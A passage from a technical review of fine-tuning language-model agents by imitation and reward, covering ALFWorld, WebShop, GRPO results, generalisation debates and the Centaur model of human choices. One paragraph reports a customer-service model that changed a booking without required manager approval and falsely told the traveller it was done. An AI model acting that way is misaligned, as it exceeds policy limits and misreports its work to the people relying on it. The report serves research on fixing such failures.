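Here $\text{OPT}_\tau$ is the reward of the optimal policy on task $\tau$ and $R_\tau$ is the agent's reward. The table gives the gaps in percent when the agent can see its energy level. The table also includes the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, an earlier method that trains a network from scratch to imitate optimal actions.

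| Agent | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 57.6 | 49.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 2, examples only | 15.9 | 31.1 | 43.2 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7 | 26 | 43 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned, with examples | 3 | 15 | 15 |

With examples alone, Llama 2 did fairly well on short tasks but hardly better than chance on 15-step tasks. Fine-tuning cut the gap at that length by almost two thirds. The fine-tuned model still used its examples. When the researchers replaced them with traces of random actions, its gap rose to about 20 percent at every length. That is larger than the original model's gap with good examples on five-step tasks, but less than half of it on 15-step tasks, so most of the improvement on the longer tasks came from fine-tuning and remained without good examples.

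In a partly observed version, the agent sees the correct energy level with probability $q$ and a random wrong level otherwise. Over ten steps, the trained model's gap was 9 percent when $q$ was 1, 10 percent when it was 0.8 and 16 percent when it was 0.5. When $q$ is 1, the problem should be the same as the fully observed one, but the ten-step gap there was 15 percent, so differences of several points between these experiments don't mean much.

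In the ambiguous version, the agent doesn't know which of one, three or five possible models of the world is correct. The solver that produces the traces can be pessimistic, choosing the action with the best worst case, or optimistic, or in between. With the pessimistic solver, the gap grew from 15 to 22 percent as the number of possible models rose from one to five. It shrank with the optimistic solver and stayed roughly level with the neutral one. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer did worse in all these conditions.

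The paper's abstract claims especially large gains over examples alone in partly observed and ambiguous problems. But the paper reports results for the untrained model only in the fully observed version, so the only support for that claim is the comparison with earlier trained networks. The baseline also can't reason in words, because the program accepts only an action. The experiment shows that training a model on optimal traces works better than showing it two of them, but not how well a model would do if it could first think about how many steps remain.

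Zhang and colleagues also tested a ten-by-ten grid in which the agent has to find a hidden goal and stay there. After training on 80 goals, the model collected about 95 percent of the best possible reward on 20 new ones. But the examples in its prompt came from an agent that knew where the goal was, so the model could read the location from them.

The paper's theory concerns a simpler system, a single layer of linear attention that learns to predict the long-run value of each action. If $M$ is the number of examples in the prompt and $N$ the number in each training sequence, the expected loss of reward compared with the optimal policy is at most

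$$C_T \sqrt{C_{\text{on}} \left( \frac{A}{M} + \frac{B}{N^2} \right)}$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on how the task describes its states and actions, and $C_T$ is at most twice the number of steps. More examples at test time and longer training sequences both help, and the error from short training sequences shrinks faster. The constant $C_{\text{on}}$ stands for an assumption. It says that the predictions don't become much less accurate in the situations that the trained agent gets itself into. Imitation often fails in exactly those situations.

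### How small errors compound

An agent that chooses correctly 99 percent of the time and can never repair a mistake has a $0.99^{30}$, or about 74 percent, chance of completing a 30-step task. At 95 percent per step, the chance is 21 percent.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard. For an agent that imitates an expert, a mistake can also make the next step harder, because it leads to a situation that the expert never entered and the traces don't contain. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. If the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert visits, then

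$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because a mistake can happen at any step and can affect every step after it. Over $T$ steps, the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path is at most $T\varepsilon$. Once it has left, it can lose at most 1 on each of at most $T$ steps, so the expected extra loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 1 percent, this bound is 9 out of a possible 30 for a 30-step task. For a 100-step task it is 100 out of a possible 100, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure.

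Quadratic growth is the worst case, though it does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a milder bound for a learner whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. In a household game, opening the wrong cabinet wastes a step or two, so $u$ is small. Buying the wrong product in WebShop ends the episode, so no later step can make up for it.

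To reach that milder bound, the learner needs training data from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, starts with ordinary imitation. The learner then acts, and the expert labels every situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats. It outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

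The ALFWorld agent carried a dirty knife back to countertop 1 and tried to clean it there. An expert would have gone straight to the sink, so no expert trace starts from that position. With DAgger, the expert would show what to do from countertop 1, and the next version of the agent would learn it. However, the expert has to be available throughout training, so DAgger can use a solver or a stronger model but not an archive of old human traces.

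Traces that contain mistakes and recoveries are a partial substitute. In one of FireAct's tests, the search tool returned an unrelated result half the time. The prompted GPT-3.5 agent's score fell from 31.4 to 22.6 percent, while the trained agent's fell only from 39.2 to 37.2. Chen and colleagues suggest the trained agent's score fell less because GPT-4's traces already contained useless search results and sensible reactions to them. They also added 47 traces in which GPT-4 stopped to reflect on its lack of progress. In one case, an agent trained on these gave up fruitless searches about the Libyan Civil War and tried a different period, which worked, but the reflective traces didn't raise the average score.

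Keeping only successful attempts removes bad examples, but it also favours attempts in which little went wrong, which are the least useful for teaching a model to recover from problems.

### Learning the procedure or the format

Much of AgentTuning's gain seems to come from teaching the model to write commands that the environment accepts, rather than how to do the tasks. When Zeng and colleagues examined failures in three environments, they found that the original Llama 2 often repeated itself or issued invalid commands. After one failed function call, it told the user to implement the function. Training removed most of these errors. The researchers conclude that Llama 2 already had much of the ability and that the traces activated it. If they are right, its 2 percent success rate in ALFWorld before training is a poor measure of what it knew about household tasks.

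Format can't explain all of the improvement, though. In the energy task, the program considered only permitted actions, so even the untrained model couldn't produce an invalid one, yet fine-tuning still reduced its gap from 43 to 15 percent. Some of that reduction may come from learning to read an unfamiliar notation, but the rest must come from better decisions.

A model trained on traces might learn from the meaning of the thoughts or only from their presence. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training models from scratch on a formal solver's reasoning steps and solutions. These models did much better than models trained on solutions alone. When the researchers trained other models on correct solutions paired with steps unrelated to the problem, performance stayed largely the same, and it improved on problems unlike those in training. The models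 trained on correct steps also sometimes reached the right solution through invalid reasoning.

The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models learn a procedure by following its steps. The extra tokens may instead allow more computation, which a model learns to use regardless of what the tokens mean. When Wei and colleagues replaced the reasoning in a prompt with dots, the gain disappeared, but they had not trained their model to use the dots. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, without ordinary language, so the words of a thought may matter more in a model that has already learned language.

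The experiment changed only the reasoning and kept the solutions. AgentTuning's unfiltered traces also contained wrong actions, and training on them produced a worse agent. Researchers could test what the thoughts contribute to an agent by keeping every action and swapping the thoughts between unrelated tasks.

### When reasoning in the traces hurts

Training on reasoning can also lower performance. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, compared models trained to write a proof before judging whether a logical statement is true with models trained to give only the verdict. The researchers generated more than 23 million statements with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

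The title refers to the shape of a task. A broad, shallow task, like a round loaf, contains many different problems that each take few steps, while a narrow, deep one, like a baguette, contains similar problems that each take many steps. One of the deep problem sets uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must hold two pigeons. The principle is obvious to a person, but a formal proof can be extremely long.

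On the broad problem sets, models trained on proofs usually did better than models that answered directly, especially among the larger models. On the narrow sets, models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole problems. The pattern held for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. This is surprising because written reasoning should help most on problems with many steps.

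Models trained on proofs gave fewer wrong verdicts overall, but on deep problems they often ran out of room before reaching any verdict, which explains some of the loss. When they reached a correct verdict, the proof was not always valid, which agrees with what Valmeekam and colleagues found.

Tong and colleagues then built a smaller problem that they could analyse mathematically. Symbols form $B$ separate chains of length $D$, and a one-layer network has to decide whether one symbol leads to another. The network trains on symbols that are close together and is tested on symbols farther apart. As the number of chains grows, the test accuracy of direct answers falls in proportion to $1/B^2$, while a network that lists the whole chain first remains accurate. Longer chains, however, favour direct answers. A network four times as wide can handle chains four times as long when it answers directly,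 but only twice as long when it writes out the chain, because it has trouble picking out the relevant symbol from a long list.

In the Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a shorter account of the work from November, Tong and Çakar give this dilution as the reason long reasoning hurts. The paper more cautiously treats the small network as evidence that the pattern isn't specific to logic, and says that unfinished proofs are an important cause in the large models.

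The study used formal proofs, yes-or-no verdicts and fixed traces, so its results can't be used to predict how a model would do with reasoning it had developed through reward-based training. An agent's thoughts also differ from a single long proof, because the agent receives observations between them and can use these to correct a mistake. Still, the task of a household agent that repeats one kind of chore over dozens of steps is closer to the baguette. Anyone who fine-tunes such an agent on traces with thoughts should train a second version on the same actions without them, and count the episodes that each version fails to finish.

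## Fine-tuning by reward on the model's own attempts

A model can learn from its own scored attempts instead of copying traces. Reward-based fine-tuning makes the successful attempts more likely. Like DAgger, this trains the model on situations its own actions lead to, but it needs only a score at the end of each attempt, while DAgger needs an expert to label every situation. The score usually depends on completing the task, though it could equally depend on matching a person's recorded choice.

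### Scoring attempts against each other

A success on a task the model nearly always completes should change its weights less than a rare success on a hard one. Most methods therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt went than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average serves as the expectation. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, give the advantage of attempt $k$ as

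$$A^{(k)} = \frac{R^{(k)} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $R^{(k)}$ is the attempt's reward, std is the standard deviation within the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model plays the knife game four times and completes it once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} = 0.433$. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and each failure an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Training weights the log-probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt by that attempt's advantage, so it pushes the probability of the successful attempt's text up strongly and that of each failure's text down more weakly. With three successes and one failure, each success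 has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure has an advantage of -1.73.

If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task. This happens often when a weak model starts on a hard task. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model completes 4.1 percent of ALFWorld games before training. It makes eight attempts per game, so if every game were equally hard, about 72 percent of its first groups would contain no success.

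### One reward for fifty steps

An ALFWorld attempt can take 50 actions, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. Suppose the agent finds the knife and cleans it, but then leaves it in a drawer and runs out of steps. Training makes all of these actions less likely, including the correct ones at the sink. When the agent succeeds, training also reinforces any unnecessary trips to cabinets along the way. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Useful actions occur more often in successes than in failures, so the errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but longer tasks need more attempts.

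Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, accept this imprecision in their method, MS-GRPO, which gives every step in an episode the episode's total reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with holes to avoid. It earned an average reward of 0.57, compared with 0.38 for a 72-billion-parameter model without this training. On the game Snake, results varied widely between training runs. The best of eight runs scored 0.45, but the average was -1.49, slightly below the large model's -1.26. A conventional game-playing network trained on Snake scored 4.58. The researchers suspect that the runs varied because the model explored too little and credit was assigned too coarsely.

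Other methods try to find the step that mattered. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model review an attempt, identify the turn where it went wrong, and try again from there. Both attempts are identical up to that turn, so the update ignores the shared part to assign credit more precisely. Including the shared part in the update lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success rate only from 92.8 to 91.4 percent. Removing the extra weight that the method gives to successful attempts had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 88.1 percent.

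Du and colleagues begin training near the end of a successful reference trace and move the starting point back as the model improves. From each starting point, the model takes a few actions, then makes two attempts to finish the task from there. The method credits the first few actions according to how often the task can be finished after them, and credits each of the two endings for doing better than the other. It needs successful traces of the training tasks and an environment that can restart mid-task, so it doesn't learn from the model's own attempts alone.

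### The same model with prompting and with training

Du and colleagues compare prompted and reward-trained versions of two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives success rates in percent. GiGPO is an earlier method that assigns credit by comparing actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
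| ReAct prompt | 12.8 | 31.2 | 11.3 | 19.5 |
| Reflexion | 21.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| Du and colleagues' method | 90.1 | 96.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |

Every reward-trained version did much better than every prompted version of the same model. At 7 billion parameters, the weakest trained version in the table had a completion rate on ALFWorld games 35 percentage points higher than that of Reflexion, the best prompting method.

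The ranking of the training methods is less certain, because Du and colleagues took all the baseline figures from two earlier papers. When Shi and colleagues ran GRPO themselves on the same 7-billion-parameter model, the model completed 93.3 percent of ALFWorld games, almost 16 points more than in the table and close to the new method's 96.1. Their result for the smaller model, 72.0 percent, agrees with the table. The uncertainty that Du and colleagues report for their own method comes from testing one trained model three times, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

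The table also lists two prompted commercial models, GPT-4o at 48.0 percent on ALFWorld and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3 percent. Both are old, so the trained Qwen models' lead over them is little evidence of how they would compare with current models. The trained models had also practised in ALFWorld and WebShop, with the same commands and kinds of task as in the test, while the prompted models had not. The comparison is good evidence that practice in an environment improves a small model's performance there, but it doesn't show that the model makes better decisions elsewhere.

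### Does written reasoning help during training?

The Qwen models in this comparison wrote out their reasoning before each action. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether this matters. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that sees its environment as images on four number and card games and a visual version of ALFWorld. In one game, NumberLine, the model has to move a number towards a target by choosing plus or minus.

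As in supervised fine-tuning, the longer thoughts can outweigh the actions. In ALFWorld, the log-probability of a thought averaged about -20, and that of an action -0.4, so Zhai and colleagues scaled the thought's share down by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid c_t) \leftarrow \lambda \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t) + \log p_\theta(a_t \mid c_t, z_t)$$

On NumberLine, training worked with a $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.5. It failed at 0.1 and below, where the thoughts had too little influence on the update, and at 0.7 and above, where they had too much.

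The researchers then trained the model without written reasoning. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 89.4 | 26.9 |
| Making 12 from two cards | 50.0 | 29.9 |
| Making 24 from four cards | 2.3 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Average of the four games | 45.5 | 24.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.7 | 16.3 |

Reasoning helped most in NumberLine and the two-card game, where the model has to read numbers and calculate with them. It made no difference in blackjack. In ALFWorld, the gain was small, and the model had already completed 17.7 percent of the games before reward training. Each score after training is the highest point on its learning curve, so small differences are unreliable. Schmied and colleagues later found a similar benefit from reasoning when they trained a small model on bandit problems.

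### Reasoning that no longer depends on the situation

A reward for success doesn't depend on the quality of the thoughts, so they can deteriorate during training. *RAGEN* (2025) describes agents that improved early in training on bandits and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and then collapsed. Their reasoning was varied at first but became repetitive. PPO delayed the collapse compared with GRPO but didn't prevent it. *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in an agent that had to make 24 from four cards. At some points in training, whatever the cards were, the agent wrote that it should append 10 to the formula and then did so.

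Repetition of this kind is easy to notice. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a less visible failure, in which the thoughts remain varied but no longer depend on what the agent has seen. They call it template collapse. If $X$ is the agent's input and $Z$ its reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The last term, the conditional entropy, measures how much the reasoning varies when the model gets the same input repeatedly. Developers often monitor a measure like this to check that training is going well. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it can fall to zero while the conditional entropy stays high.

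To detect this, the researchers take a piece of reasoning and calculate the probability the model assigns to it given each input in a batch. If the reasoning responds to the situation, the input that produced it should usually give it the highest probability. Pure boilerplate would be matched to the right input only 1.6 percent of the time in a batch of 64. A measure based on this idea correlated at 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. The measure is therefore useful as a warning sign but not as a precise predictor.

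Template collapse may happen because group advantages provide little guidance when all attempts at a task get nearly the same reward. The training objective usually also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for varied text. Neither depends on whether the reasoning fits the task, and together they dominate the update when rewards barely differ. Wang and colleagues address this by training in each round only on the tasks whose rewards varied most between attempts. This made the reasoning more dependent on the input and improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and writing code. Reward training can therefore preserve reasoning that depends on the task, but fluent and varied thoughts are not enough evidence that it has done so.

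### Imitation and reward from the same traces

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation and reward more directly than Du and colleagues' table, which does not include imitation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one set of expert traces in several ways. One version imitated the experts' actions, and another did the same and then continued with GRPO. They also tried a new first stage, ACT. At each step of an expert trace, the model sees the expert's action and one it had proposed itself, in random order. It reasons about which is better and gets a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's, regardless of the content of its reasoning. The method assumes that the expert's action is better, which is usually but not always true.

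The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are success rates in percent. ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, has an average score out of 100.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without reasoning | 32.6 | 24.9 | 18.2 | 17.0 |
| Prompt with reasoning | 50.0 | 39.3 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Imitation | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Imitation, twice as long | 84.8 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
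| Imitation, then GRPO | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| ACT, imitation, then GRPO | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement over prompting on ALFWorld, but it added only 3 points on ScienceWorld. The fairest test of reward is to compare GRPO after imitation with imitation for twice as long, because both versions went through the training data the same number of times. GRPO scored 8 to 12 points higher in all four columns, though it used more computation because the model has to write eight responses for each input. More reward training didn't always help. A second round of GRPO without ACT lowered the ScienceWorld score from 30.5 to 20.1.

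ACT's own contribution is smaller. Liu and colleagues replaced its reward with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without having it generate new ones. With the same pairs and later stages, the resulting model came within 3 points of ACT in every column. Removing the instruction to reason during the ACT stage lowered scores by about 4 points on WebShop and 6.5 on ScienceWorld, but slightly improved results on unseen ALFWorld games.

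They also tested how much the ACT model's choices depended on its reasoning, using 400 new pairs of actions. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 80.8 percent. When they inserted a plausible but wrong argument, the original model chose the action the argument supported 82 percent of the time, and the ACT model did so 28 percent of the time. This resistance to bad arguments is useful in an agent, but it also means that a person who used the inserted argument to predict the ACT model's choice would usually have been wrong.

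### Does imitation only memorise?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reward helped a little more on unseen ALFWorld games than on familiar ones. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, had made a much stronger claim, which became a common summary of the difference between the two methods. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In a card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the directions changed from compass points to left and right. The prompt stated the new rule each time. These are the scores under the new rules, in percent:

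| Task | Starting model | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The navigation scores count correct steps, not completed routes. Imitation destroyed an ability that the model already had, while reward training improved it slightly. But reward training started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize its output format. Reward training also doesn't fully prevent such losses, since the model that Carta and colleagues trained this way in BabyAI-Text lost most of its ability when synonyms replaced the familiar commands.

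Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause. They trained models to play Sokoban with the commands up, down, left and right, then told them to use numbers instead. Success fell to almost zero. They then gave the same new instructions in a version of the game that still accepted only the old commands, and success was about as high as in training. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instruction. It had never changed during training, so they could succeed without learning to follow it. When the researchers used four random words as the commands in each training example, the models handled new commands well.

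Training on varied instructions didn't prepare models for harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, but training on traces that included reasoning did. When the data had both, imitation matched or outperformed reward training. However, the traces came from a Qwen model that the researchers had first trained by reward on the same tasks, so imitation generalised well here partly because the models were copying behaviour learned through reward training.

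Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that how well imitation compares with reward training also depends on the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve kinds of task outside mathematics. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse with one correct solution per problem, but reward training had used eight attempts per problem. Imitation nearly caught up when it used as many correct solutions as reward training had produced, about 39,000, and did about as well when it used all 138,000 attempts, including the wrong ones. It overtook reward training when 90 percent of its data came from the reward-trained model and 10 percent from a larger one.

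Wrong attempts can help in training models for mathematics because many of their steps are correct. This may not hold for agents, since Zeng and colleagues got better agents by removing failed traces from the training data. In both Hou and colleagues' study and Lin and colleagues' study, the best data came mostly from a reward-trained model.

The disagreement continues. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats the advantage of reward training as real and tries to close the gap by filtering the imitation data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the earlier studies differed in their training conditions and that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. The same objection applies to Liu and colleagues' comparison, where the imitating model learned from actions alone. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that imitating a few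 actions without reasoning, under one fixed instruction, generalises badly. Many varied traces that include reasoning can remove much of the difference, but in the two studies most favourable to imitation, most or all of those traces came from a reward-trained model.

### Away from the training tasks

Liu and colleagues gave difficult science questions to models trained only on ALFWorld, which is a harder test of generalisation than new rules for a familiar game. The original Qwen3-8B answered 51.5 percent correctly. The model trained by imitation dropped to 44.6 percent, while the one that continued with GRPO stayed close to the original and the one trained with only the ACT stage scored 53.4 percent. Here, reward mainly helped the model keep abilities it already had.

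Dilkes and colleagues found that transfer between games depended on the direction. Training on Snake raised the average reward on Frozen Lake from -0.21 to 0.05, but training on Frozen Lake hardly changed the score on Snake. They also tested a version of Snake in which the apples were described in the prompt as poisonous and took away a point each. The agent that had best learned normal Snake did considerably worse on this version than the untrained model, because it kept going for the apples. The average over all eight runs fell only slightly, so the severity of the problem varied between runs. The failure resembles the one that Lin and colleagues found in imitation, since in Snake, too, the meaning of an apple had never changed during training.

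Reward training on single questions can also make a model worse at tasks with several turns. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained this way tended to repeat their first answer when a user told them to try again, whereas a model without this training revised it. An agent needs to change course when an action fails, so a reasoning model that does well in mathematics may still do poorly as an agent.

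Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, report a more encouraging result from a Microsoft test of customer-service agents. In one task, a traveller wants to change a hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. Kundu and Milletari then trained the model for 50 steps on tasks outside the test. The reward depended on the records the agent left behind, so a false report of success earned no reward. After training, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. The number of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 out of 507.

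## What it means to follow human reasoning

Kundu and Milletari rewarded their customer-service agent for leaving the booking records in the right state. A hotel that wanted to test a new booking page would need a model of its customers. Rewarding that model for completed bookings would train it badly, because customers mistype things, overlook good offers and often leave without booking, and the model would have to do the same.

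Researchers often call a model's reasoning human-like without comparing it with any person's. In their survey of fine-tuning on written reasoning, Chen and colleagues define human-like reasoning through the Six Thinking Hats, a framework in which coloured hats stand for ways of thinking such as planning, creativity, intuition and criticism. A model shows "timely reflection", for example, if it goes back to a faulty step and tries another route. A model could do this and still reason unlike anyone who has worked on the problem. To find out whether a model follows human reasoning, researchers have to compare it with records of how people worked on the problem, which they can do at four levels.

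### Choices, errors, steps and explanations

The least demanding level is making the same choices as people. A model reaches this level if it usually predicts which option a person chooses, or what share of a group chooses a given option.

Matching a person's errors and pace of learning is harder for a model than matching their correct answers. Suppose a pupil gets 95 of 100 sums right. A calculator agrees with her on those 95 but not on the other five, which reveal the most about how she adds. To match her, a model would have to give the same five wrong answers and improve with practice at the same pace.

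A model that makes the same choices as people might not go through the same intermediate steps. Suppose a participant in an experiment can have 3 points for certain or a lottery ticket with an 80 percent chance of 4 points, and she takes the 3 points. She may refuse any option that could pay nothing, or she may have weighed the ticket's higher average against its risk. Both procedures lead to the same choice here and in many similar lotteries. But if the ticket could win, say, 30 points, she would still refuse it under the first procedure and might take it under the second.

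The last level is giving explanations that people accept. A program could follow the participant's exact procedure but explain nothing if it only pressed a button. Conversely, most people would accept "she prefers certainty" as an explanation, whichever of the two procedures she used.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) includes an example transcript in which a participant takes a sure 3 points over a lottery ticket worth 3.2 points on average. A model trained to collect points would learn to choose the ticket every time, so it would mispredict this participant. Training a model to succeed and training it to imitate people lead to the same choices only where people choose well.

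### Centaur

Binz and colleagues built Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They transcribed by hand 160 experiments, including slot-machine games, memory tests and lotteries, into text. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. The collection, Psych-101, holds 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people but doesn't record what they thought.

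The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B by training a low-rank correction that added 0.15 percent to its parameters. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions or the payoffs.

They held back 10 percent of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with the original Llama model and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. They also tried experiments that were not in the training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better. The rows are not comparable because the number of options differs.

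| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

For new participants, Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically gave the person's choice a probability of 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Llama came close to the cognitive models by continuing the transcripts, without any training on the experiments.

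Some of the altered tasks are stronger tests than others. The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the same two-step game. Psych-101 had no slot-machine games with exactly three options, but it did have games with two and with more than three. Only the third task, logical reasoning, was a new domain. Fine-tuning clearly improved on Llama there, but the questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If these questions did too, uniform guessing would score $\log 5$, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur, which would mean that Centaur was still too confident in wrong predictions.

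All these scores come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real earlier choices in the prompt. Simulating a participant is harder, because the model has to continue from its own choices. Musslick (2025) suggests that a simulator that reliably behaves like a person across cognitive tasks could be an advance for psychology comparable to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in three kinds of experiment. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did, whereas the models that Schmied and colleagues tested settled on one option too early. In a game that separates two ways of learning from reward, Centaur's runs showed the same mixture of strategies as a group of people.

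### The dispute over Centaur

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist in Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. In a story for *Science*, republished by the website Kritik Bakis as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, O'Grady (2025) reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that the testers could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

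The digit result is more telling. Psych-101 includes an experiment on remembering digits, but Centaur can copy any part of a list in its prompt, while a person has to remember the list. Centaur can therefore match people's responses in ordinary experiments without sharing the memory limit that causes their errors.

The result on reaction times is harder to interpret. Binz and colleagues had estimated response times indirectly, on the principle that people take longer when a choice is more uncertain. A statistical model based on the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for 87 percent of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 77 percent for the cognitive models. That uncertainty can thus track how long people take, even though Centaur gives impossible times when prompted for them.

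Bowers's deeper objection is that Centaur explains nothing. He compares it to a digital clock and the mind to an analogue one. The two can show the same time, but taking the digital clock apart would reveal little about springs and gears. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks a theory, though it regards Psych-101 as a valuable resource. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces behaviour also shares the mechanism behind it, and recommends examining the training data carefully before interpreting the model's scores.

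Binz and colleagues had partly conceded the point. Pirolli notes that they presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition in their 2024 draft, but later tempered the claim for publication. The conclusion of *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* leaves the task of translating Centaur into a unified theory to future research.

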